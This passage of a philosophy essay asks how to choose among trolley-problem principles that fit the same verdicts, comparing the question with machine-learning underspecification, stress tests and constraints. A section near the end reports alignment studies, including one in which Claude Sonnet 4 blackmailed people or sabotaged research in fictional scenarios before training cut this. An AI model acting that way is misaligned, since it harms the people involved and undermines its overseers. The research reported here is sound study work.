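Equal credences aren't neutral, because they depend on how someone divides the list, as the two versions of the force rule showed. The weights could instead reflect the share of philosophers who accept each principle, but those philosophers have read many of the same books, and in one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two studies the order of the cases influenced which principle they endorsed. If the weights favour simple rules, they depend on the vocabulary used to state the rules. Background theories about persons or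 the purpose of morality are probably the best source of weights, because they can draw on evidence other than the trolley verdicts. But if those theories strongly favour one rule, the vote adds little.

### Disagreement and agreement as evidence

A philosopher can use a vote among principles to identify cases that need more thought, or as evidence that the majority is right. The first use requires much weaker assumptions. If "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" are both serious candidates and they disagree about the trap door, the familiar verdicts haven't settled that case. This is true even if the two rules share most of their errors, and regardless of how many other rules agree with each. The disagreement also suggests asking next whether means or force matters more.

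The list has to be limited to serious candidates, because the full set of rules that fit the judged cases gives conflicting answers on every unjudged case, and she would always abstain. She also needs somewhere to send the difficult cases, as a hospital can pass a patient's scan to a doctor when an ensemble abstains. A person standing next to the trap-door switch can't do this, since doing nothing is one of the two options and leaves five people to die. Abstaining is more useful for a committee writing rules in advance, because it has time to deliberate.

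Agreement among the rules is weaker evidence than disagreement. All four trolley rules permit diverting a trolley onto a bystander to save five crates of fruit, because his death isn't a means to saving the fruit and nobody pushes him. The rules agree because the verdicts used to form them came only from cases with five lives at stake.

A majority vote is evidence of correctness only if the voters are right more often than chance on cases of the relevant kind and their errors are fairly independent. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority. An engineer can estimate accuracy and independence from labelled examples, provided the new inputs resemble them. A philosopher has no labels for the disputed cases, and the earlier counts showed that a perfect record on the old cases doesn't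 help. Her shortlist of rules will do better than chance only if she had a good reason for choosing them, and she would need to defend that reason separately from the vote.

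## Can stress tests show which principle is right?

When several principles are equally good, the cases on which they disagree might settle which is correct, though a vote can't. Engineers stress-test models for a similar reason. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a contract. A contract here is an explicit statement of how a model should behave that the model's outputs could prove false.

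### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some feature and compares performance across the groups, as in the earlier comparison of diagnostic accuracy by skin type. A shifted test measures average performance on a different set of inputs, such as photographs from a new camera or with artificial damage. Some reporting standards for medical AI require shifted tests. A contrastive test changes an individual input in a particular way and checks whether the output responds as it should.

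Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests can all expose a faulty trolley rule. In the earlier railway example, "forbid if means" is the correct rule, and "forbid if both" gives wrong answers only in the rare trap-door cases. A stratified test can reveal this error, although the tester may need thousands of cases to collect a few dozen with trap doors. A shifted test reveals it by making trap doors common. A contrastive test starts from the push case and removes one feature at a time.

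| Rule | Push becomes trap door (force removed) | Push becomes collision (means removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid if means | still forbids | now permits |
| Forbid if force | now permits | still forbids |
| Forbid if both | now permits | now permits |
| Forbid if either | still forbids | still forbids |

Two small changes are enough to tell all four rules apart because each rule has its own pattern, but someone still has to know which pattern is correct to pick the right rule.

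### Contrast sets

Ordinary test sets often share the gaps in the training data. In one collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second. A model can use those words as clues and still do well on the test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who built a data set slightly edit examples from its test set, usually so that the right answer changes. For instance, in one sentence an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.

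Gardner and colleagues edited test examples from ten language data sets. One person could produce roughly 1,000 good examples in about a week. Models did worse on the edited examples than on the original tests, by up to 25%. They also used a stricter measure, which counts a success only if the model is right about every example in a group of related ones. A model that gets each of four examples right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 41% of the time.

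They advise against looking at a model's answers while editing examples, because the examples then tend to target that model's quirks. Philosophers often do the opposite and devise a case as a counterexample to a particular principle. Such a case may refute the principle, but a collection of them is a poor guide to how the principle compares with competing ones.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every input close to the original. Trolley cases test moral principles with the same limitation. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) tested 46 dilemmas and found that people's judgments depended on intention, personal force, who benefits, and whether the death was avoidable. Treating these four features as yes/no gives sixteen kinds of case. If a rule either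 permits or forbids the act in each kind, the four trolley cases leave twelve verdicts open, so 2^12 = 4,096 different rules pass all four.

### Choosing between models with a few labels

An expert writing a contrast set needs some idea of what a model might get wrong. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to find the disputed cases automatically. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A model could score perfectly by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds.

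Their method trains several predictors together on one shared network. Each predictor has to fit the labelled photographs. The engineer also supplies unlabelled photographs of the kind the model will meet later, which might include cows in deserts, and training makes the predictors' answers on these as close to statistically independent as possible. For two predictors with answers a and b, it reduces their mutual information,

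Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero when one answer gives no information about the other. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well, because a predictor could always give the opposite answer to its partner while relying on the same feature. The engineer then labels a few of the photographs on which the predictors differ most and keeps the predictor that gets the most of them right. One cow in a desert may be enough.

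Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background on which each model did worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using new labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%. The new method, also with two predictors, scored 82.4%. The labels made little difference unless training had produced a good candidate to choose. With four of these labels, the new method did better than two rival methods that used 128.

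The results were weaker on a set of celebrity photographs, where the misleading feature was less predictive. The method scored 55.0% on the hardest group. The best competing method scored 81.1% when engineers tuned its settings using that group's accuracy, but only 40.6% when they used average accuracy.

The trolley rules show why the number of predictors matters. Suppose the unlabelled cases contain equal numbers of switches, trap doors, collisions and pushes. Among the four rules that fit the switch and the push, only "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" are exactly independent, so two predictors would tend to learn those. A verdict on the trap door would then be enough to choose between them. But if "forbid if both" is correct, each predictor gets either the trap door or the collision wrong, and the method can't return the right rule. With four predictors, total mutual information is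 lowest when each learns a different rule, so the correct rule would be among them.

### Which rule describes people's judgments?

Greene and colleagues ran contrastive tests on people. They report average ratings rather than the percentage of people who approved, and say that their key results also held for yes/no answers in the tests where they collected them.

In one experiment, people rated four versions of the footbridge case on a nine-point scale of acceptability. Pushing the man by hand averaged 3.89, and pushing him with a pole averaged 4.15. Dropping him through a trap door averaged about 5, whether the switch was next to him or far away. Only the change from a pole to a switch, which removes personal force, made a significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that people react to physical contact or closeness, and so against the rule about closeness in the earlier vote.

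The experiment with 366 people varied means and force separately, and the reanalysis sorted 19 older dilemmas by the same two features. The older dilemmas used a seven-point scale on which 1 means forbidden and 4 means permissible.

| Features of the act | 366 people, nine-point scale | 19 dilemmas, seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 5.9 | 4.25 |
| Means only | about 5.9 | 3.58 |
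| Force only | 6.25 | 4.53 |
| Both | 4.98 | 2.92 |

The first column fits "forbid if both", because only the act with both features stands out. The second fits "forbid if means", because both kinds of act that use a death as a means fall below "permissible" and the other two don't.

A rough calculation gives the same result. Suppose each rule predicts one average for the acts it permits and another for those it forbids. In the first column, "forbid if both" then accounts for 89% of the variation among the four averages, and "forbid if means" for less than half. In the second column, "forbid if both" accounts for 69% and "forbid if means" for 83%. "Forbid if force" and "forbid if either" each account for less than 20% in both columns. This leaves two plausible rules, and which one describes people better depends on the dilemmas.

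A contrastive test can also mislead if the cases differ in more than one way. Some earlier studies found that people judged the loop case more harshly when the victim's body stopped the trolley than when a weight behind him did. Greene and colleagues attribute this to the wording, which called the victim a "heavy object" only in the first version. In their own experiment, people rated the two versions almost identically.

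### The missing answer key

An engineer who photographs a cow in a desert to test a classifier already knows that it is a cow, but a philosopher who wants to know whether "forbid if both" is right about the trap door usually has to consult another intuition, of the same kind as the ones the rule was meant to fit. Even perfect data on what people think would not show whether they are right.

Greene describes two ways to use such data. If people's judgments depend on a feature that still seems morally important on reflection, the description of their judgments can become a principle. If the feature seems unimportant, we have reason to distrust the judgments that depend on it. Greene thinks personal force is unimportant, because if a friend phoned from the tracks for advice, we wouldn't say the answer depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. He is also suspicious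 of the distinction between means and side effects, and thinks a better understanding of moral psychology favours consequentialism.

A philosopher who accepts this may discard the verdict against pushing. That leaves only the verdict on the switch, and eight of the sixteen possible rules fit it, including the one that permits all four acts. The experiments can therefore lead one person to "forbid if both" and another to the rule that permits all four acts, depending on what each already believes about force.

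Engineers can use judgments about relevance in a similar way. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle, and in training each digit always appeared with the same kind of vehicle. The researchers could see which part of the image each predictor relied on, and they knew that the vehicle was the part that mattered, so they could choose the right predictor by looking at a single training image, without any new label. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect would say they likewise know that it matters whether harm is used as a means, but Greene would disagree.

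Experts do not agree even on whether to push the man. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 56% of 1,740 respondents accepted or leaned towards not pushing him, 22% favoured pushing him, and 5% said there is no fact of the matter.

### Should we trust intuitions about strange cases?

Critics doubt that trolley cases are a good guide to ordinary morality. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) object that such dilemmas are amusing rather than sobering, and that they neither resemble the situations people encounter nor engage the same psychological processes as those situations. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how the role of the person who acts affects judgments about what he should do. When they moved the problem from trolleys to a more familiar setting, the effect reversed.

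People may also judge a different case from the one described. Greene and colleagues told participants that pushing the man would stop the trolley, then asked what they thought would happen in real life. Those who expected a worse result tended to rate the act as less acceptable. They may have been judging a push that kills the man and saves nobody, although Greene and colleagues note that participants could instead have reached their verdicts first and adjusted their expectations to match.

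The best evidence on the other side is that the pattern is so widespread. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in every country found the switch most acceptable, then the loop, then the footbridge. Approval levels varied considerably and were lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. A discussion in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* argues that such a robust ordering needs an explanation, perhaps an innate cognitive mechanism.

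This is good evidence that the ordering isn't noise or a local custom, but weaker evidence that it is correct, since an innate mechanism could give everyone the same mistaken reaction.

A better defense of the intuitions is that the verdicts on familiar cases are intuitions too, so someone who distrusts intuition in general has nothing left to fit a principle to. Critics therefore need a specific reason to think judgment gets worse in strange cases. The role reversal and the doubts about whether the push would work are such reasons, but they apply to some cases more than others. For example, a trap door with a clear outcome may be no harder to judge than a push.

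Even an unreliable intuition is some evidence. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of judging correctly any case that separates "forbid if means" from "forbid if force". If she judged eleven such cases, there would be a 75% chance that most of her verdicts favoured the right rule. As with votes among models, this holds only if her errors are independent, so it helps to vary the setting as well as the feature. Greene and colleagues did this when they repeated the footbridge comparison on an overloaded speedboat. Participants again judged pushing a passenger overboard more harshly than accelerating so that he fell off.

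### Tests that need no answer key

Suppose someone gives different verdicts on two descriptions of a case that differ only in a way that can't matter morally. If the case has a right answer, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. This gives a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the answers. If a person's verdict changes on 30% of such pairs, at least 15% of her verdicts across all the pairs are wrong.

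People often fail tests of this kind. For example, the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments. Christensen and colleagues standardised the length, style and question format of their dilemmas because earlier research had found that all three influence moral judgment. Some verdicts would change even if the wording didn't, so a researcher should also repeat some questions word for word. If verdicts change on 10% of identical questions and 30% of reworded ones, the rewording probably explains only the 20-point difference.

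A stress test requires someone to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that can itself be a moral question. Moving the trap-door switch closer to the victim looks irrelevant to most people, but not to the philosopher in the earlier vote who thinks the push is wrong because of closeness. Swapping the names of two strangers or reversing a yes/no question is less likely to matter morally.

A consistency test also can't show which of the four trolley rules is right. Each rule depends only on means and force, so its verdict stays the same however the case is worded, and all four pass. Verdicts that change with the wording are a reason to distrust the person or model that supplied them.

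Engineers can also compare models' explanations without knowing the correct answers. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a proposal by Hinns and colleagues to detect underspecification by checking whether models from the same training procedure rely on different features. A similar check on moral principles could distinguish "forbid if means" from "forbid if force" before anyone had thought of the trap door case, but it wouldn't show which principle was better.

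### Omission and yes–no bias in language models

These tests are easier to run on language models than on people, because researchers can ask a model the same moral question in many forms. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting.

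In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues replicated this and found another bias. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question could change their advice even when the physical act was the same. The human participants had no such tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, while people did not.

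A researcher has to ask the question both ways to separate the two biases. Suppose she asks a model whether Joe should hit the switch, and then whether he should leave it alone. A model with only an omission bias answers "no" and then "yes", while one with a strong yes–no bias answers "no" both times. If she asks only the first question, she can't distinguish either bias from a principle against killing.

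The yes–no bias may come from the fine-tuning that companies use to make a chatbot behave well, according to 404 Media's report on the paper. If so, newer models with different fine-tuning may not share it. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so the results don't show how current models behave.

Test writers don't have to produce every variant by hand. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built a system for generating tests and used 30,000 of them to look for 30 biases in 20 models. The tests concerned decisions in general rather than moral verdicts.

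The yes–no bias would also affect the experiment suggested earlier, in which copies of a model learn from switches and pushes and then judge trap doors and collisions. A copy that always answers "no" would appear to forbid all four acts when asked whether each is permissible, and to permit all four when asked whether each is forbidden. An experimenter would therefore have to ask every copy both questions before deciding which of the four rules, if any, it had learned.

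## Can added constraints narrow the choice?

Unlike a stress test, a constraint can rule out a principle without anyone having to judge the disputed case. It limits how verdicts on different cases can fit together, so anyone who accepts it can reject a principle whose verdicts violate it, even if the principle matches every verdict given so far.

### Adding a wrong-making feature

If means and personal force matter at all, they presumably count against an act. This suggests a constraint called monotonicity, under which adding a wrong-making feature never makes a forbidden act permissible. A rule that forbids the trap door but permits the push violates this constraint, because the push has the same features as the trap door plus personal force.

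Requiring monotonicity rules out none of the four trolley rules. Each permits the case with neither feature and forbids the case with both, so adding a feature never changes a verdict from "forbid" to "permit".

The constraint is more useful when there are more features. The only verdicts in the table are that the case with none of the features is permissible and the case with all of them is forbidden.

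| Features | Rules that fit | Monotone rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 18 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 166 |
| 5 | about 1.07 billion | 7,579 |

With four features, monotonicity removes 99% of the rules, but the remaining rules still conflict on every unjudged case. For any case with some but not all of the features, one remaining rule forbids exactly the acts that have at least that case's features, and another forbids exactly the acts that have any feature the case lacks. Both rules are monotone and fit the two verdicts, but the first forbids the case and the second permits it.

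The remaining rules, however, no longer divide evenly on whether to forbid a given case. With three features, 5 of the 18 rules forbid any given case with one feature, and 13 forbid any given case with two. That majority isn't a reason to forbid cases with two features, since nobody has shown that the 18 rules are equally likely to be right.

A stricter constraint requires a rule to give each feature a fixed weight and forbid an act when the total weight of its features is high enough. With three features, this removes none of the 18 rules, and with four it removes only 18 of the 166. One of the removed rules forbids acts with features A and B, or C and D, but permits A with C and B with D. No weights can produce that pattern, because the two forbidden pairs together contain the same four features as the two permitted pairs, and so have the same total weight.

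Monotonicity narrows the choice much more when the verdicts are well chosen. In the earlier consent example, everyone accepted the verdicts of "forbid if both" on four cases in which the victim hadn't consented, and 16 rules fitted those verdicts. If lack of consent counts as a wrong-making feature, anything permissible without consent must also be permissible with it. That settles the switch, the trap door and the collision, so only the push with consent remains open and 16 rules become two. This excludes the rule that nobody would defend, which forbids the switch only if the victim consents. People might seriously debate the remaining question of whether consent makes the push permissible.

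Someone still has to say which features are wrong-making, and a particularist would deny that any feature always is.

### Invariance across environments

Engineers would like a constraint that rules out models relying on shortcuts. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses training data from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals.

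*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a model with two parts. The first, Φ, extracts features from the input, and the second, w, turns them into a prediction. The model is invariant if the same w is the best possible use of those features in every environment. IRM looks for the invariant model with the lowest total error, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) puts it. In symbols, it minimises

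Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w′ of Rₑ(w′∘Φ) for every environment e,

where Rₑ is the model's error in environment e.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in blurry photographs from two countries. The animal's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in both countries, while the background gives it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely heavily on the background. A model that uses only the background should assign its answer a probability of 90% in the first country and 80% in the second, so no single mapping from background to probability is best in both. A constraint that requires the same mapping to be best in both countries therefore excludes this model and keeps the one that uses shape. In a third country, where the background gives the right answer only 10% of the time, the shape model would still be right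 75% of the time.

IRM can't distinguish between the trolley rules. Each rule fits the verdicts on the switch and the push perfectly, so it already has the lowest possible error in every environment. The same is true of any rules that fit the verdicts exactly, however many environments the verdicts come from. IRM can help only when a shortcut is more reliable in some environments than in others, and so far means and force have predicted the verdict equally well in all of them.

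Even on data with unreliable shortcuts, such methods have a disappointing record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark with seven datasets and nine methods meant to work in new environments. The researchers found that ordinary training, when implemented carefully, did as well as the best published methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose between the models it produces. Engineers usually have no labelled data from the new environment, so they can't pick the model that does best there.

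Later results also show little improvement from IRM, though another constraint did better. In one comparison from *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 52.7% accuracy over three environments and IRM averaged 53.2%. In the hardest environment, they scored 21.1% and 21.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper's own method scored 59.9% there and about the same as the others in the other two environments.

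In practice, engineers replace the strict constraint with a penalty for violating it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can have a small penalty and match the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data, but behave like an ordinarily trained model on the rest. If a new environment is different enough, the model fails there much as the ordinary one would. The penalty therefore leaves the choice of model underspecified, as did the test score it was supposed to supplement.

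A penalty can also make the fit worse. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising error and a penalty together may raise the error on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible. A philosopher can likewise use a constraint only to break ties between principles that fit the verdicts, which is safer if the verdicts are reliable. If they aren't, it may be better to let the constraint overrule some of them.

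### Treating like cases alike

Universalizability is probably the least controversial constraint in ethics. R. M. Hare argued that anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong any other act with exactly the same general features. It can't matter that the victim is Bob in particular, or that the agent is me.

Suppose the trolley table had a third column for whether the victim is Bob, and the only verdicts were for the switch and push cases in which the victim is not Bob. Of the 64 rules that fit those verdicts, only the four original trolley rules do not use the new column. Universalizability removes the column, which rules out the other 60, but it does not narrow the choice among the original four because none of them mentions a particular person.

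Someone could also get around it by describing Bob in general terms, perhaps by his exact height, job and birthmarks. J. L. Mackie distinguished this weak form of universalizability from stronger ones that require us to imagine ourselves in the other person's place, or to give weight to their tastes and ideals. The stronger forms exclude more principles, but it's easier to deny that morality requires them. Hare thought that universalizability, properly understood, leads to a kind of utilitarianism, but many philosophers who accept the weak form reject that conclusion.

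### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few general premises restrict a moral ranking to a very specific form. The ranking covers lotteries (options with uncertain results) for a fixed group of people. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so a number uᵢ can represent how much person i wants each outcome, and the value of a lottery to that person is its average utility. The moral ranking must satisfy the same axioms. It must also respect unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good, and if some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

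It follows that the moral ranking orders options by a weighted sum,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

with positive weights. Roughly, unanimity makes W depend only on people's utilities, and because W and the utilities both average over lotteries, the dependence has to be linear.

Any positive weights satisfy these premises, so infinitely many rankings remain. Adding anonymity, the principle that swapping people's positions makes no moral difference, makes the weights equal, but this requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which the theorem doesn't provide.

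Suppose the six people in a trolley case care only about surviving, and all care equally. The equal-weight sum then ranks saving five above saving one, whether by hitting the switch or by pushing the man. If it is always permissible to bring about the better outcome, pushing is permissible and all four trolley rules are wrong. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong can deny that bringing about the better outcome is always permissible, since Harsanyi's theorem is about which options are better, not which acts are permissible.

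She could also reject one of the premises, as Peter Diamond did on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a drug, and giving it to either would be equally good. The expected-utility axioms then imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

The unanimity premise faces a different egalitarian objection. Suppose that in one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob lives well while the other lives badly. In a second lottery, it decides whether both live well or both live badly. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so the premise implies that the lotteries are equally good. Someone who cares about inequality may prefer the second because it never leaves one person worse off than the other.

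Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, because the utilities that represent a person's preferences needn't measure her welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Giving one person 100 units of welfare and another none produces a total utility of 10 + 0 = 10, while giving them 36 each produces 6 + 6 = 12. The equal division has the higher total utility, although it contains 28 fewer units of welfare. So two people who accept the theorem can still disagree about how to divide welfare if they disagree about how welfare relates to preference.

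### Constraints that leave nothing

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people. When our choices affect how many people will exist, constraints that each seem reasonable can together exclude every principle.

A version of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how this can happen. Population A has 1,000 people, each with 100 units of welfare. In B, the same people have 101 units each, and 99,000 extra people, whose lives are barely worth living, have one unit each. Population C has 100,000 people with three units each.

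B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people and more total welfare, distributed equally. But many people think A is better than C, because no number of lives barely worth living can make up for the loss of 1,000 excellent ones. If "better than" is transitive, these three judgments are inconsistent. Giving up any one of them allows a different principle.

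| Principle | Ranking, best first | Judgment given up |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | C, B, A | A is better than C |
| Highest average welfare | A, C, B | B is better than A |
| Highest welfare of the best-off person | B, A, C | C is better than B |

Philosophers have long argued about which to give up. Gustaf Arrhenius showed that the problem doesn't depend on these particular constraints, by proving a series of impossibility theorems from weaker ones. One theorem has five conditions, which are roughly as follows:

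- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- A slight gain for one person doesn't justify reducing a very large number of excellent lives to barely worth living.
- A slight loss for one better-off person can be worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
- For some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
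- Some group of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Given some assumptions about how welfare levels are ordered, no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. A philosopher who insists on every condition is therefore left with no principle, and dropping one requires a reason for dropping that condition rather than another.

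### Writing the reasons into the training data

Engineers can also try to guide a model towards one generalisation by including a reason with each example. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) tested this on reinforcement-learning agents. In some tasks, several features predicted the reward perfectly during training, much as means and force both predict the trolley verdicts. When the agents also learned to predict a written explanation, the explanations could influence which feature the agents relied on once the features no longer occurred together.

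More recent experiments use language models. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report a deliberately simple one in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box. The examples fit both "box mathematical answers" and "box every answer". The trained model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

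But the model also generalised more broadly without being given a relevant reason. A sentence stating only that the question was one of a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain the increase. By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding an instruction during training could stop a model from generalising an unwanted trait, but only if the instruction's meaning fitted the trait.

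De la Fuente and Conmy also tested moral content using advice questions that involved animals. One set of answers gave the animals' suffering as the reason for its recommendations. Another kept the practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons instead. Models trained on the first set showed more concern for animals on new questions. This is close to giving two students the same verdicts with different reasons. However, the judge scored how much concern the answers expressed, so a model could score well by imitating the tone of its training data without changing its recommendations.

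In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then used responses that made the same choice but more often discussed the ethics, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The new responses may have been better in other ways too, but this is good evidence that the reasons mattered.

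*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rival principles. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which both principles always led to the same choice of crew.

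When the principles conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the two copies learned different principles from identical verdicts, depending on the text they had been given beforehand.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the other principle, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

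Baines and colleagues see this as a weakness of the method, which it is if the conflicting examples are mistakes. But those examples also broke the tie, because profit now fitted all of the charter model's examples while the charter fitted only 98%. A learner guided by fit should therefore have switched to profit. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to help the agent learn the right goal.

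Written principles also covered new cases less well than examples did. The researchers trained models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and taught the other two only through the documents. In the larger model, the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier result by Li and colleagues. Models first read documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, then trained on examples that favoured cream cheese. If the models had learned the reason, the cheese examples should have strengthened their support for affordable or American things in general. Baines and colleagues tested six models with each reason and found this effect clearly in six of the twelve combinations.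 Most of the results in their paper come from a single seed, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), training on a different kind of document had little lasting effect. One model was trained on stories about AI systems that behaved well and another on stories about systems that behaved badly, with explanations of the systems' choices. After both models were trained to reason about mathematics and programming, they behaved about equally well on realistic tests.

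*MoralReason* (2025) comes closest to moral philosophy. It trained models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning, and reports that models became better at applying the utilitarian and deontological frameworks to new scenarios. But those frameworks often recommend different acts, so the models may have learned from the differing verdicts as well as the reasons.

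Generalisation therefore often follows the written reasons, but not reliably. Even when it does, the experimenter chose the reason. Baines and colleagues could install either the charter or the profit motive about equally well with the same examples, so successful training is no evidence of which principle is better.

### Simplicity

A preference for simple principles can break almost any tie, but simplicity depends on vocabulary, so the preference can favour either of two rival rules. In English, "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" are equally short. Another language might have no word for force, but have words for means and for "mismatch", which describes acts with exactly one of the two features. Its speakers could still say "forbid if means", but would have to express "forbid if force" as "forbid if means or mismatch, but not both". In a language with words for force and mismatch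 but not means, the force rule would be shorter.

Vocabulary matters less when there is a lot of data. Translating a principle from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, which is insignificant if rival principles need thousands of extra words to cover their exceptions. With only a dozen verdicts as data, the added length could exceed that of the principle itself.

### Where a constraint gets its support

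Suppose a philosopher adds the constraint that muscular force is morally irrelevant. Of the four trolley rules, only "forbid if means" satisfies it, because each of the others gives different verdicts on some pair of cases that differ only in force. If she decides instead that it doesn't matter whether a death is a means, only "forbid if force" is left. If she adds both constraints, no rule is left, because the switch and the push no longer differ in any way that matters. So she can choose among these results by choosing which features to call irrelevant.

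She needs support for the constraint that doesn't come from her preferred verdict on the trap door. She has some in the case of force, since we don't think using less muscle makes a poisoner less guilty than a strangler. This is another moral verdict, but people can accept it without settling the trolley problem. The support isn't conclusive, because force might matter only when the killing also saves lives. If her only argument is that the constraint gives the right answer about the trap door, she has assumed that answer and could simply have added it to the list of verdicts.

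Engineers face the same temptation when they tune a method. On Lee and colleagues' celebrity photographs, one method looked much better when engineers chose its settings by its accuracy on the hardest group. A philosopher does something similar if she tries several constraints and keeps the one that supports her principle. She can guard against this by choosing the constraint before she works out which rules it removes, and by asking whether she would keep it if it counted against her principle.

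Universalizability and monotonicity pass this test fairly well. People accept them for reasons unrelated to trolleys, at least once they agree on which features make an act wrong, but the two constraints rule out none of the four trolley rules. Harsanyi's premises also have independent support, from the theory of rational choice, and together with anonymity they are strong enough to decide the trap-door case if the better outcome is always permissible. But someone who is more confident that pushing the man is wrong than that morality should treat lotteries as Harsanyi did can reasonably treat this result as evidence against the premises.
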